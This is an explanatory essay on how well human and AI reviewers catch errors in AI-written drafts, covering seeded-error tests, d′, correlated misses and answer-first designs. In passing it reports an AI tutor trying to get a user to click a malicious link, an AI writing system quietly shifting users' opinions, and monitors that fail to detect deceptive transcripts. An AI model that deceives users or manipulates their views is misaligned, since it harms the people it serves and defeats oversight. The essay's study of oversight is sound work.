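Worried nurses check a patient more often and write more notes. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested software that turns these habits into a green, yellow or red warning for the whole team, without asking nurses whether they are worried. The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units to show the warning or not. Across 60,893 hospital stays, patients on units with the warning had a 35.6 percent lower risk of death. They were also about 25 percent more likely to be moved to intensive care unexpectedly, perhaps because staff acted sooner.

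The trial tested the whole warning system, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from intuition. But it suggests that a person's behaviour can reveal a concern that colleagues would otherwise miss. A reviewer who rereads a sentence three times may be showing a similar sign, though the nurses were watching patients who often got visibly worse.

### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists are the clearest case of people sensing that something is wrong without being able to say what. In *Finding cancer in mammograms* (2013), Evans and colleagues briefly showed radiologists mammograms, some with subtle abnormalities. The radiologists could tell abnormal images from normal ones with a d′ of about 0.7 after a quarter of a second and up to about 1 after two seconds. But when they saw an image for half a second and then had to mark the abnormality on a blank outline, they did no better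 than chance. People without radiology training could not detect the abnormalities.

Radiologists seem to respond to the overall look of the tissue. Evans, Haygood and Cooper (2016), in *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, found that radiologists could identify these cases even when they saw only the opposite breast, which had no tumour. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, showed 23 radiologists earlier mammograms from women who later developed cancer. The radiologists detected a difference even in images without visible signs of the disease.

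The signal's existence is well established, but there is some dispute about whether it is so vague. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* reports that radiologists picked up some information about the location of lung nodules in 200 milliseconds, and cites a similar finding for mammograms. Expertise is clearly necessary, since in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* untrained people did no better than chance even with unlimited time.

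The signal is still weak. With a neutral criterion, a d′ of 1 means catching 69 percent of the abnormal images and flagging 31 percent of the normal ones. If five women in 1,000 had cancer, only about one in 90 of the women flagged would have it. The impression is also not very consistent. *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* tested 39 radiologists on the same images on two occasions. Only 13 were consistent enough across the two occasions to meet the minimum standard of reliability, and the radiologists agreed poorly with one another.

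### Hunches in a card game

The Iowa gambling task is the experiment people most often cite as proof that the body can know something before the mind does. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues reported the best-known version in *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997). Participants drew cards from four decks to win play money. Two decks paid $100 a card but had penalties so large that anyone who kept choosing them lost money. The other two paid $50 a card, with penalties small enough that they made money overall.

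The researchers measured how much participants sweated before each choice. After the first 20 cards, and then after every ten, they asked participants what they knew and felt about the game. The ten healthy participants started sweating more ahead of choices from the bad decks, and favouring the good decks, before they could explain which were better. Three never figured out how the game worked but still chose well. Six patients with damage to the front of the brain showed no such sweating and kept choosing badly, even though three of them figured out how the game worked.

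Maia and McClelland (2004) suspected that the questions had been too vague. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, they had people play the same game but asked them to rate each deck and estimate what it would pay. Participants who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better, and often knew this before they consistently acted on it. As in the choice blindness experiments, people could report much more when researchers asked the right question.

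Maia and McClelland showed that the earlier experiment had not established that sweating came before conscious knowledge. They did not measure sweating themselves, so they did not show that the bodily response was absent or useless. The bad decks also had larger wins and losses, so participants may have sweated because more was at stake. Bechara and colleagues later replied that their theory was about emotion helping people to decide, with or without conscious knowledge.

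Even on the original interpretation, the game is a poor model for reviewing, because every card immediately showed the player what they had won or lost. The planner may approve a false figure and never learn that it was false.

### Two conditions for trusting intuition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, had studied fire commanders and nurses whose intuition often served them well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they largely agreed. They adopted the view that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue brings stored knowledge to mind. A nurse who senses that a baby is ill is doing much the same as someone who notices that a friend looks tired.

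On this view, an intuition deserves trust only under two conditions:

- The environment contains regular cues, so that what the person perceives has a stable connection with what is true or what will happen.
- The person has had enough practice to learn those cues, with prompt and clear feedback.

A burning building usually gives some warning before it collapses, and a fire commander soon finds out whether it collapsed. Long-term political forecasting has no comparable warning signs because, in Kahneman and Klein's view, history is too complex to predict, so decades of experience don't help.

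Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He infected them himself by examining their tongues without washing his hands between patients. His hunches kept coming true, which must have made them seem excellent.

Kahneman and Klein also point out that someone can be skilled at one part of a job and unskilled at another. They call this fractionated expertise, and give the example of auditors who are good at checking accounts receivable but may be much worse at spotting fraud. People have trouble seeing where their own skill ends, because a correct intuition feels no different from an incorrect one. Confidence depends largely on whether the available information fits together, even if it is sparse or unreliable.

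This fits the planner well, because in fifteen years at the city they have had many chances to learn what is normal for local buses. They might feel equally confident judging a scheme abroad, but their experience gives them much less reason to be.

### Whether AI errors have regular cues

Some errors in AI text have regular cues. A figure may break a rule of arithmetic, or a date on page two may contradict one on page one. The AI proofs that mathematicians graded sometimes cited a "well-known result" where there was a gap in the argument. A reviewer who checked many such claims might learn to feel uneasy at the phrase.

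Error A has a different kind of cue, because it conflicts with the planner's memory of the city. This cue works with any model, since it depends on how the sentence compares with the city, regardless of who or what wrote it. Error B has no cue on the page, so no amount of practice would teach the planner to recognise a false figure like the 14 percent by its appearance.

Even where there are cues, feedback is a problem. When the planner doubts a figure and looks it up, they soon learn whether the doubt was justified, but when they feel no doubt, they usually learn nothing. In the invented example of schemes abroad, six of every seven doubts were unfounded, while 82 percent of the false claims raised no doubt. The planner would therefore see many false alarms and hardly any of the errors they missed. They would naturally learn to worry less, which is the wrong lesson if the missed errors are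 serious.

A nurse who wrongly thinks a patient is stable will often see the patient get worse, but a false figure in a council briefing may never come to light, or may do so two years later, when nobody remembers who approved it. Better models may make it harder for reviewers to learn, because there will be fewer errors to learn from. In the University of Oxford's *Doctors' gut feeling should not be ignored*, Ann Van den Bruel similarly notes that doctors now have less experience of serious infections because vaccination has made them rarer.

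### Recognising AI writing and recognising errors

Some people develop a reliable feel for AI text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people whether articles were written by a human or an AI model. Half of the articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and a model wrote the other half from the same titles. Four people who rarely or never used AI for writing labelled 57 percent of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52 percent of the human ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.1. Five people who often used AI for writing correctly labelled 93 percent of the AI articles and mislabelled only about 3 percent of the human ones, which gives a d′ of more than 3.

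The five heavy users took part in further rounds, and their majority vote was wrong about only one of 300 articles. They noticed words that the models overused, such as "crucial" and "testament", along with formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The researchers never told them which answers were right, so they had probably learned these cues at work, where they knew which drafts came from a model because they had asked for them. Both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions were therefore met, at least for these five. They were a selected group, since the researchers found one excellent judge and then recruited four others with similar backgrounds.

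Most of the cues also worked on OpenAI's o1-pro, a model new to all five readers. Four of them still caught at least 90 percent of its articles. The fifth had caught 87 percent of the articles by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4o, but caught only 17 percent of o1-pro's because they relied too much on informal language as a sign of a human author. When the researchers also had o1-pro disguise its style, this reader caught none. These models are now two years old, so the experiment can't show whether the same cues work on current ones.

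Being able to recognise AI writing does little for a reviewer, who already knows that an AI system wrote the draft. The true and false sentences in the planner's briefing have the same style, so recognising that style doesn't help the reviewer tell them apart (a d′ of zero for errors).

People may also mistake one skill for the other. A planner who notices the vague ending and the overused words may feel that they have spotted what is wrong with the briefing, although they have learned nothing about whether the 14 percent is true. That feeling can be unreliable. In Russell and colleagues' experiment, people who rarely used AI for writing were close to guessing, but they rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for heavy users.

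### Losing the skill

Even a well-trained intuition may fade if a machine takes over the practice that produced it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four centres in Poland had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths during the examination, but doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared these unassisted examinations from the three months after the system's introduction with examinations from the three months before.

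Nineteen experienced doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before an AI system was introduced. Afterwards, in examinations without AI, they did so in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. Perhaps they had come to rely on the AI to direct their attention and searched less carefully without it.

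The study doesn't establish that AI caused the fall. It compared two periods and had no comparison group of hospitals without AI, so the patients or something else may have changed between them. The centres also performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Even if AI was responsible, the doctors may have lost a habit of attention they could quickly recover, rather than the ability to recognise an adenoma.

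In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those who used the assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a reviewer most needs. The experiment covered only one short task and shows people failing to gain a skill rather than losing one. But new reviewers who start their careers checking drafts instead of writing them may never develop the intuition that organisations expect of them.

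When the autopilot disconnected on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude and put the plane into a stall. Hallsworth attributes this partly to skills they hadn't used for years. Reviewers may also lose their skills, but more gradually and without an accident that makes the loss obvious.

### Influence that experts can't feel

Tim Requarth, who writes about AI in science, gives another reason not to rely on an expert's sense that all is well. In *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, Requarth (2026) describes a neuroscientist who asks AI for feedback on grant proposals but isn't worried about its influence, because her "mind is active". Requarth accepts that she can probably tell when a suggestion is scientifically wrong, but argues that the feedback may also change which problems she thinks about without her noticing, even if she rejects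 every suggestion.

Requarth cites an experiment in which estate agents valued houses after seeing listings with altered prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the listed price influenced them as much as it did students. The students admitted this, whereas most of the agents denied it and said they had judged the house and the neighbourhood. In a more recent study, people wrote essays with an AI system that suggested biased ways to finish their sentences. Their opinions moved towards the suggested bias, most didn't notice, and warning them made no difference.

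These studies make a good case that people can't detect influence by asking themselves whether they feel influenced. They provide less evidence about whether experts can detect errors. A listed price doesn't contradict anything an estate agent knows, so there is no reason to expect it to make the agent uneasy. The essay writers weren't experts on the issues they wrote about, and Requarth acknowledges that nobody has yet tracked scientists using AI in their own field over time. Experts do sometimes defer to faulty advice, but the pathologists and physicians who did so in earlier experiments had first formed a view that conflicted with it.

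When AI output influences what the reviewer thinks about, it may never produce such a conflict. The planner's briefing discusses bus lanes almost entirely in terms of journey times. The planner might correct the year in Error A, feel that their expertise had been enough, and never ask how the new lanes would affect the shops on Harbour Road.

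## Measuring how many errors a reviewer catches

The council could give the planner the feedback that everyday reviewing lacks by seeding errors, which means deliberately placing known errors in the material to measure how many a reviewer catches. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney similarly suggests that banks periodically inject errors into AI output, track whether reviewers detect them and share the results anonymously with the team.

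### How to run the test

1. Choose the types of error. For the planner these would be wrong facts about the city (like Error A), plausible false figures from elsewhere (Error B) and invalid inferences to believable conclusions (Error C).
2. Plant them in real drafts at a known rate and keep a list, so that someone can take them out before anyone acts on the drafts.
3. Tell reviewers that the test is happening, but not which passages contain the planted errors.
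4. Have the reviewer rate every passage before looking anything up, for example from 1 (sure it is right) to 5 (sure it is wrong).
5. Choose the rating that counts as a flag, then work out the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and d′ for each type of error.

A rating made after the reviewer has opened the sources reflects the checking as well as the reviewer's gut feeling. Coney suggests asking reviewers for confidence scores both before and after they verify the work.

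The rating should also be separate from the decision to approve. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) tested AI models as reviewers of code changes that looked plausible but were wrong. At a high effort setting, Claude Haiku accepted 28 wrong changes, but it named the defect in 16 of those reviews. A test that recorded only the verdicts would have counted all 28 as errors the reviewer never noticed.

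Each type of error needs its own false-alarm rate, taken from correct passages of the same kind. The planner's invented figures from earlier give a d′ of about 2.5 for the city's own bus lanes and about 0.3 for schemes abroad. Pooling equal numbers of passages on both would give about 1.3, which is far from the value for either subject.

Passages without planted errors may also contain real ones. If 5 percent of them do, and the reviewer flags 60 percent of the wrong passages and 10 percent of the right ones, the false-alarm rate will appear to be 12.5 percent rather than 10 percent, because some of the flags counted as false alarms mark real errors. Somebody therefore has to check the flags on these passages before counting them against the reviewer.

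### One reviewer and 1,000 outputs

Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a reviewer has a hit rate of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. The reviewer catches 30 errors, misses 20 and flags 95 good outputs, so 24 percent of the 125 flags are correct.

If only five of the 1,000 outputs are wrong, the same reviewer catches three errors and flags about 100 good outputs. The reviewer is as good at spotting errors as before, but a colleague who checks the flagged outputs will find only about one error in every 34, or 3 percent.

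Sensitivity is the same in both cases:

d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.10) = 0.25 + 1.28 ≈ 1.5

Now suppose the reviewer gets tired of raising false alarms and flags only 2 percent of good outputs. If sensitivity stays the same, z(H) must be 1.53 − 2.05, or −0.52, so the hit rate falls to about 30 percent. A more suspicious reviewer with the same sensitivity could catch 90 percent of the errors, but would also flag 40 percent of the good outputs. An organisation can estimate these trade-offs from one test by using the ratings from 1 to 5, counting only the 5s as flags, then the 4s and 5s, and so on.

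The table applies the three criteria to 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong. The last two columns show how a flag, or the absence of one, changes the odds that an output is wrong.

| Criterion | Errors caught | Good outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right | A flag multiplies the odds by | No flag multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 15 | 19 | 44% | 15 | 0.71 |
| Middle | 30 | 95 | 24% | 6 | 0.44 |
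| Suspicious | 45 | 380 | 11% | 2.25 | 0.17 |

Organisations often summarise a reviewer by the percentage of correct decisions, which is a poor measure when errors are rare. The reviewer with the middle criterion decides correctly on 88.5 percent of the outputs, while someone who approves everything unread is correct on 95 percent. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports a similar result from comparing four automated evaluators with human judgements of whether AI agents had complied with a policy. The evaluators agreed with the human labels between 59.5 and 67.2 percent of the time, while answering "compliant" in every case would have agreed with them 68.8 percent of the time.

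Reporting only the errors caught is just as misleading. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers on AI-written scientific code, which included changes with planted defects and 69 control changes without them. The best model, gpt-5.6-sol, caught 46 of the 47 defects that reached the review. But it also rejected 40 of the control changes, so its d′ was only about 1.8. Most of its catches came from a readiness to reject, though most of the reviewers' objections to the control changes were about real weaknesses in the code or its tests.

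Published false-positive rates also may not be comparable, because researchers divide by different totals. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports the share of a reviewer's flags on error-free copies that a panel judged clearly false. A more structured prompt cut GPT-5.5's false flags on machine-learning papers from 12 to 9, but the false-positive rate rose from 9 to 13 percent because total flags fell from 131 to 69. The false-alarm rate used to calculate d′ is instead the share of good passages that the reviewer flags.

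### What unease and calm are worth

With the middle criterion, the reviewer flags 60 percent of wrong outputs and 10 percent of right ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of an error by a likelihood ratio of 60 ÷ 10, or 6. The reviewer fails to flag 40 percent of wrong outputs and 90 percent of right ones, so the absence of a flag multiplies the odds by 40 ÷ 90, or 0.44. If 5 percent of outputs are wrong, the odds start at 1 to 19. A flag then raises the chance of an error from 5 to 24 percent, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 2.3 percent.

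Unease is therefore stronger evidence than calm. A flag multiplies the odds of an error by 6, but the absence of a flag divides them by only 2.25, because this reviewer feels calm about two in every five errors.

Whether unease is stronger evidence than its absence depends on the reviewer's criterion, however, as the table shows. Unease is stronger whenever the hit rate is closer to 50 percent than the false-alarm rate is, which is normal for people who flag sparingly. In the extreme case of the doctors in Flanders, a gut feeling multiplied the odds of a serious infection by 25.5, but having no gut feeling only reduced them to about 0.68 times their previous value. The reverse is true of the suspicious reviewer in the table, whose flags are weak evidence of an error, but an output they let through is probably safe.

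A reviewer's calm can also seem more valuable than it is when errors are rare. If 0.5 percent of outputs are wrong, about 99.8 percent of the outputs the middle reviewer doesn't flag will be right, but 99.5 percent of all outputs were right before any review. For invented figures on schemes abroad, the planner's calm multiplies the odds of an error by 0.93, so the council learns almost nothing from the planner's lack of concern about the 14 percent.

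### How many seeded errors are enough

A small test measures a reviewer's hit rate only roughly. If a reviewer catches 18 of 30 seeded errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true hit rate runs from about 42 to 75 percent, so the reviewer could plausibly miss more than half of all errors or catch three-quarters of them. The estimate for each type of error is even rougher. If the 30 errors are split evenly among three types, a score of six out of ten on one type gives an interval from 31 to 83 percent.

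With 300 seeded errors and the same share caught, the interval narrows to between 54 and 65 percent. An organisation would need about 150 seeded errors per reviewer to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two reviewers with hit rates of 60 and 75 percent.

Waiting for real errors would take far longer than planting them. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, it would take about 6,000 outputs to get 30 real errors, and somebody would have to check every output to find them. Planting errors at a higher rate saves time, but reviewers probably flag more readily when errors are more common (the prevalence effect). A hit rate measured on drafts in which one passage in ten is wrong may therefore be too high for everyday work. If only the reviewer's readiness to flag changes, d′, which measures how well the reviewer distinguishes wrong passages from correct ones, will still apply.

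Repeated results can also make a test look larger than it is. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared ways of running AI code review on planted defects. One arrangement found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24, which looked like a clear difference (p = 0.017). But the 24 runs were the same eight cases run three times each, and once Kwon allowed for this, p rose to 0.0625. Similarly, ten reviewers reading the same 30 errors provide good evidence about those errors, but much less about errors in general. Several errors in one briefing are not independent either, since a reviewer who reads it at the end of a long day may miss them all.

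### What journal reviewers and doctors catch

Medical journals have used planted errors to test their reviewers since the 1990s. The best-known trial is Godlee et al. (1998), *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*. According to the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), the researchers added eight weaknesses to a paper that a weekly medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on a median of two of the eight. Nobody found more than five, and 16 percent found none.

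Four of the five groups knew they were in a study. The fifth received the paper in the journal's usual way, and its performance was not statistically significantly different. This is some evidence that telling reviewers about a test doesn't change how well they do.

A larger trial got similar results. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, gave 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors. On average the reviewers found 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30 percent. Some received training between papers, face to face or from a self-taught package, but it made little difference.

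These scores come from written reports, so an error that a reviewer noticed but left out counts as missed. The low scores are unlikely to be mainly the result of reviewers stopping once they had found a flaw bad enough to justify rejecting the paper. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors than those who didn't. Among those who recommended rejection, more than 60 percent identified the paper's biased randomisation (a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments), compared with fewer than 40 percent of the others.

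Doctors did about as well with AI-written text. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one dealt with all four. Yet 90 percent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

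Some of the doctors who let errors through had read the drafts. For each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors did not properly fix the error, but Epocrates reports that only 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts were sent entirely unedited. So at least a fifth of the time, a doctor read a faulty draft closely enough to improve the message but did not properly fix the error.

On average, reviewers caught about a third of the errors, which is sobering for any organisation that assumes its reviewers catch most of them. These reviewers read carefully and had time to think and write comments, so first impressions could well catch fewer. But the average depends heavily on what the errors are, and none of these results includes a false-alarm rate.

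### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

Two reviewers who each miss 40 percent of errors will together miss just 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4) and catch 84 percent only if the errors one reviewer misses are no harder than average for the other to catch.

Suppose instead that half the errors resemble Error A and half resemble Error B, and that each reviewer catches 95 percent of the first kind and 25 percent of the second. Each still catches 60 percent overall. Almost no errors of the first kind get past both reviewers, but 56 percent of the second kind do, so together the reviewers catch about 72 percent of all errors. The second reviewer adds 12 percentage points, half of the 24 we would expect if the two reviewers' misses were independent.

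The pair will also raise more false alarms. If each reviewer independently flags 10 percent of good outputs, the pair will flag 19 percent. At that false-alarm rate, the original reviewer could have caught about 74 percent of the errors alone by flagging weaker doubts. In this example, the pair catches slightly fewer because the second reviewer has the same blind spots as the first.

The correlation φ measures how far two reviewers' misses coincide. It is 0 when they are independent and 1 when both miss exactly the same errors. If each misses a share *m*:

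share that both miss = *m*² + φ*m*(1 − *m*)

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared the errors of 416 human raters with those of AI models on 3,957 questions with known answers. Errors correlated at 0.41 between humans and models, and at 0.60 between two models, Sonnet and Gemini. These were errors in answering questions rather than in reviewing drafts. If the same correlations applied to two reviewers who each miss 40 percent of errors, a person and a model would together catch about 74 percent, and two models about 70 percent.

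A person may lose some of that advantage by consulting the model. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, groups of three unassisted raters voted for the right answer 36.7 percent of the time, compared with 20.6 percent for groups who saw the model's suggested answers. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational and don't prove that the assistance caused the difference. Still, an organisation should test its reviewers with whatever AI help they use at work, since a hit rate measured without it could be too high.

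Checkers with a common origin can miss even more of the same errors. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested programs that detect AI-written text, including two from the same developer. One of the two missed 36 percent of the texts that the other had missed, but only 4 percent of the texts that the other had caught. Two planners who trained in the same department may similarly miss the same errors, though the figures for these programs can't be applied to people.

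Pooling can still be worthwhile. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. But if the eleven systems Litvak lists had missed errors independently, the chance that even one error would get past all of them would have been under 2 percent. Seven errors got past all of them, and each was an omission, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so some of the benefit of pooling may have come from making more comments.

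### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

The main weakness of seeding is that planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own. Someone who alters a figure by hand may forget to change the total that depends on it, but a model that invents a figure usually writes the surrounding text to fit. Litvak's first set of errors was so basic that the AI systems caught nearly all of them, and making the test hard enough required deleting text.

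The choice of errors can determine the result. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook programming bugs, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, on every attempt. The next set of bugs broke conventions that a reader could not infer from the code, such as how insurers divide a premium over part of a year. Across models from three families, detection rates for bugs like these ranged from 0 to 100 percent. A council that seeded only errors like A would similarly overestimate its planner's ability to catch errors.

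Overestimating the hit rate also means underestimating how many errors remain. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker on published AI papers. Researchers confirmed 263 of the mistakes it reported in 60 papers. The checker also caught 60 percent of 90 planted mistakes. If it was equally good at finding real ones, the papers contained about 438 mistakes, and it missed about 175. If it caught only 40 percent of the real ones, it missed about 395.

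Direct evidence on how well people catch a model's own errors is scarce. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. They did much better than the doctors who reviewed Biro and colleagues' faulty drafts, but all six results concern a single error. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, cites a larger improvement, with human review cutting clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Those errors were probably closer to Error A, since a reviewer can often compare a transcript with the recording or with what they remember saying.

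An organisation can make its test more realistic by collecting errors its AI system has made and planting them in later drafts, in proportion to how often each type occurs. The collection will still leave out errors nobody has found, which probably include many like Error B. To estimate how common undiscovered errors are, the organisation has to take a random sample of approved drafts and check every claim against its source, whether or not it looks suspicious.

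## Setting up review so that doubts are raised and checked

Once the council knows roughly how many errors of each type its planner catches, it can decide which parts of a draft the planner reads, whether they commit to an answer before seeing the AI system's, and what happens after they mark a sentence. Most choices that improve detection also take more time.

### Which passages need a person

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested having an AI system answer the questions on which its confidence is high and sending the rest to people. The questions covered facts, science, long texts and deceptive AI behaviour. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered 68.9 percent correctly by itself, and majority votes of people recruited online were right 49.9 percent of the time. The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9 percent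 of the questions, so perfect sorting would have added 8.9 points to the model's score. The best method the researchers tried added 0.4 points, far too little for a study of this size to distinguish from chance.

The sorting relied on the model's confidence, and the model was often just as confident when it was wrong. On transcripts of AI assistants that might be deceiving someone, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. There was more to gain in an October 2026 study by Shi and colleagues on safety tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe actions, where perfect sorting between people and the Sonnet model would have raised accuracy from 65.3 to 78.0 percent. But across 260 variations of their method, the best sorting rule averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone.

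Sorting by the kind of claim looks more promising. In one set of fact-finding questions, Xu and colleagues found 12 that people got right and the model got wrong, and all 12 needed only a single lookup. Shi and colleagues had a language model decide from a question's content whether to trust the person or the AI. This kept more of the people's right answers than one of the confidence-based methods, but it also overruled more of the AI's right answers. That drawback matters less in a review, where a person's doubt leads to a check rather than replacing the AI's text.

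For the planner's briefing, the sorting could follow the three types of error:

- Claims about the city, like Error A, go to the planner.
- Figures from elsewhere, like Error B, go to someone who opens the source, because the planner can seldom judge them.
- Arguments, like Error C, go to the planner, but set out in steps.

Somebody has to do the sorting, and a claim that lands in the wrong pile gets the wrong check.

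### Answering before the AI does

A reviewer who answers before seeing the AI's answer will notice if the two differ. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested answering first and two other ways of making people think before they accept advice, which researchers call cognitive forcing. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The simulated AI advising them picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

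When the AI was wrong, people in the three forcing designs found the right ingredient 27 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for those who saw the suggestion immediately. People with no AI found it 49 percent of the time, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. The three designs did about equally well, which means the study doesn't show that answering first is better than a 30-second wait.

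The overall scores imply that forcing also led people to reject slightly more of the AI's correct suggestions, about 33 percent compared with 28 percent. If rejecting a suggestion counts as flagging it, d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, which is a real improvement but still leaves people poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones. The more people trusted the AI and liked using it, the worse they did when it was wrong, so a satisfaction survey would be a bad way to choose between designs.

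Later tests suggest that people easily give up a first answer. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people read witness statements and judged how likely a defendant was to be guilty. In the third case, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged the case before seeing this assessment, 66.2 percent were right, compared with 36.8 percent of those who had already seen it. But after the first group saw the assessment and could confirm or change their judgment, only 43.2 percent were right, which was not significantly better than the 34.2 percent in the group that started with the AI's assessment. Few people in either group adopted the AI's verdict outright. Most of those who were wrong chose a "medium" probability of guilt.

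The method can also have no effect. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the AI's influence on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Shi and colleagues suggest trying the answer-first approach but did not test it.

The courtroom experiment suggests recording the reviewer's first answer, given before seeing the AI's assessment. If it conflicts with the draft, somebody should check, even if the reviewer now agrees with the AI. This will produce false alarms. In the two cases where the AI was right, only 35.1 percent of the people who answered before seeing its assessment got both right, compared with 63.2 percent of those who saw the assessment first. If the first group's errors on the two cases were independent, about two in five of their first answers were wrong.

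Preparing a full answer before reading a two-page briefing would mean writing the briefing. Instead, before opening it, the planner could spend five minutes noting when the first lane opened, what evidence would show that a lane works, and what the council needs to hear about besides journey times. Noting what the council needs to hear gives the planner a chance of noticing omissions, such as the effect on shops in Harbour Road.

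### Splitting a draft into questions

Another way to divide the work is to have the AI suggest answers and the person choose. For 122 of the questions GPT-5-mini was least confident about, Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two likeliest answers, each with a brief explanation. People adopted its suggestion 77 percent of the time when the model was right and 61 percent of the time when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. The suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17 points on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, the gain was 5 points and not statistically significant.

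Other participants answered smaller questions. The model split each problem into about nine parts, answered the parts it was confident about, left the rest to people and combined everything into a final answer. This did not produce the same lopsided pattern, but it did not help much either. On problems the model got right on its own, final accuracy was 36 percent, compared with 44 percent for unaided people. On the others, it was 21 percent, compared with 19 percent for unaided people. Neither difference was significant. Xu and colleagues suggest that people relied on the model less because they didn't see its answers directly, although the interface displayed a proposed answer to each part.

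Shi and colleagues found the lopsided pattern when they tested a revised version of this method. On questions that the Gemini model got wrong, groups who worked through subquestions were right 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 36.2 percent for unassisted groups. On questions it got right, they did 11.5 percentage points better. The comparison is observational, but how people worked could explain the pattern. In one set of questions, the model had already filled in 96 percent of the parts, so people were mostly rereading its answers. Splitting a task probably preserves a person's independent judgement only if they have to answer some of the parts themselves.

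Splitting can also leave out the most important question. In one of Xu and colleagues' transcripts, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model split this into ten questions about topics such as weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The method got every deception case wrong, though there were only a few cases of each kind.

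Reviewers would miss Error C in the same way if a briefing were split into factual claims. One person would confirm that well-enforced lanes cut delays, another that delays on Harbour Road fell, and nobody would check whether the conclusion follows. The list of questions therefore needs one about whether the conclusion follows wherever the briefing says "therefore" or "must".

### Reasons for accepting and doubts without reasons

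Asking people to explain their decisions can help. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave students in a data science course eight AI suggestions for improving proposals they had just written. Four were bad, including one that offered a false or misapplied theory with made-up references and another that drew a conclusion the results did not support. In the main comparison, 65 students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

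Writing reasons cut acceptance of the bad suggestions from 65 to 41 percent. Acceptance of the good ones was 86 percent with reasons and 81 percent without. With rejections counted as flags, d′ rose from about 0.5 to 1.3, so the students who wrote reasons were better at telling good suggestions from bad, not just more inclined to reject. Deciding on each suggestion separately seems to have had little effect by itself. Of the students who did this without writing reasons, 31 percent accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32 percent of a third group, who could accept everything at once.

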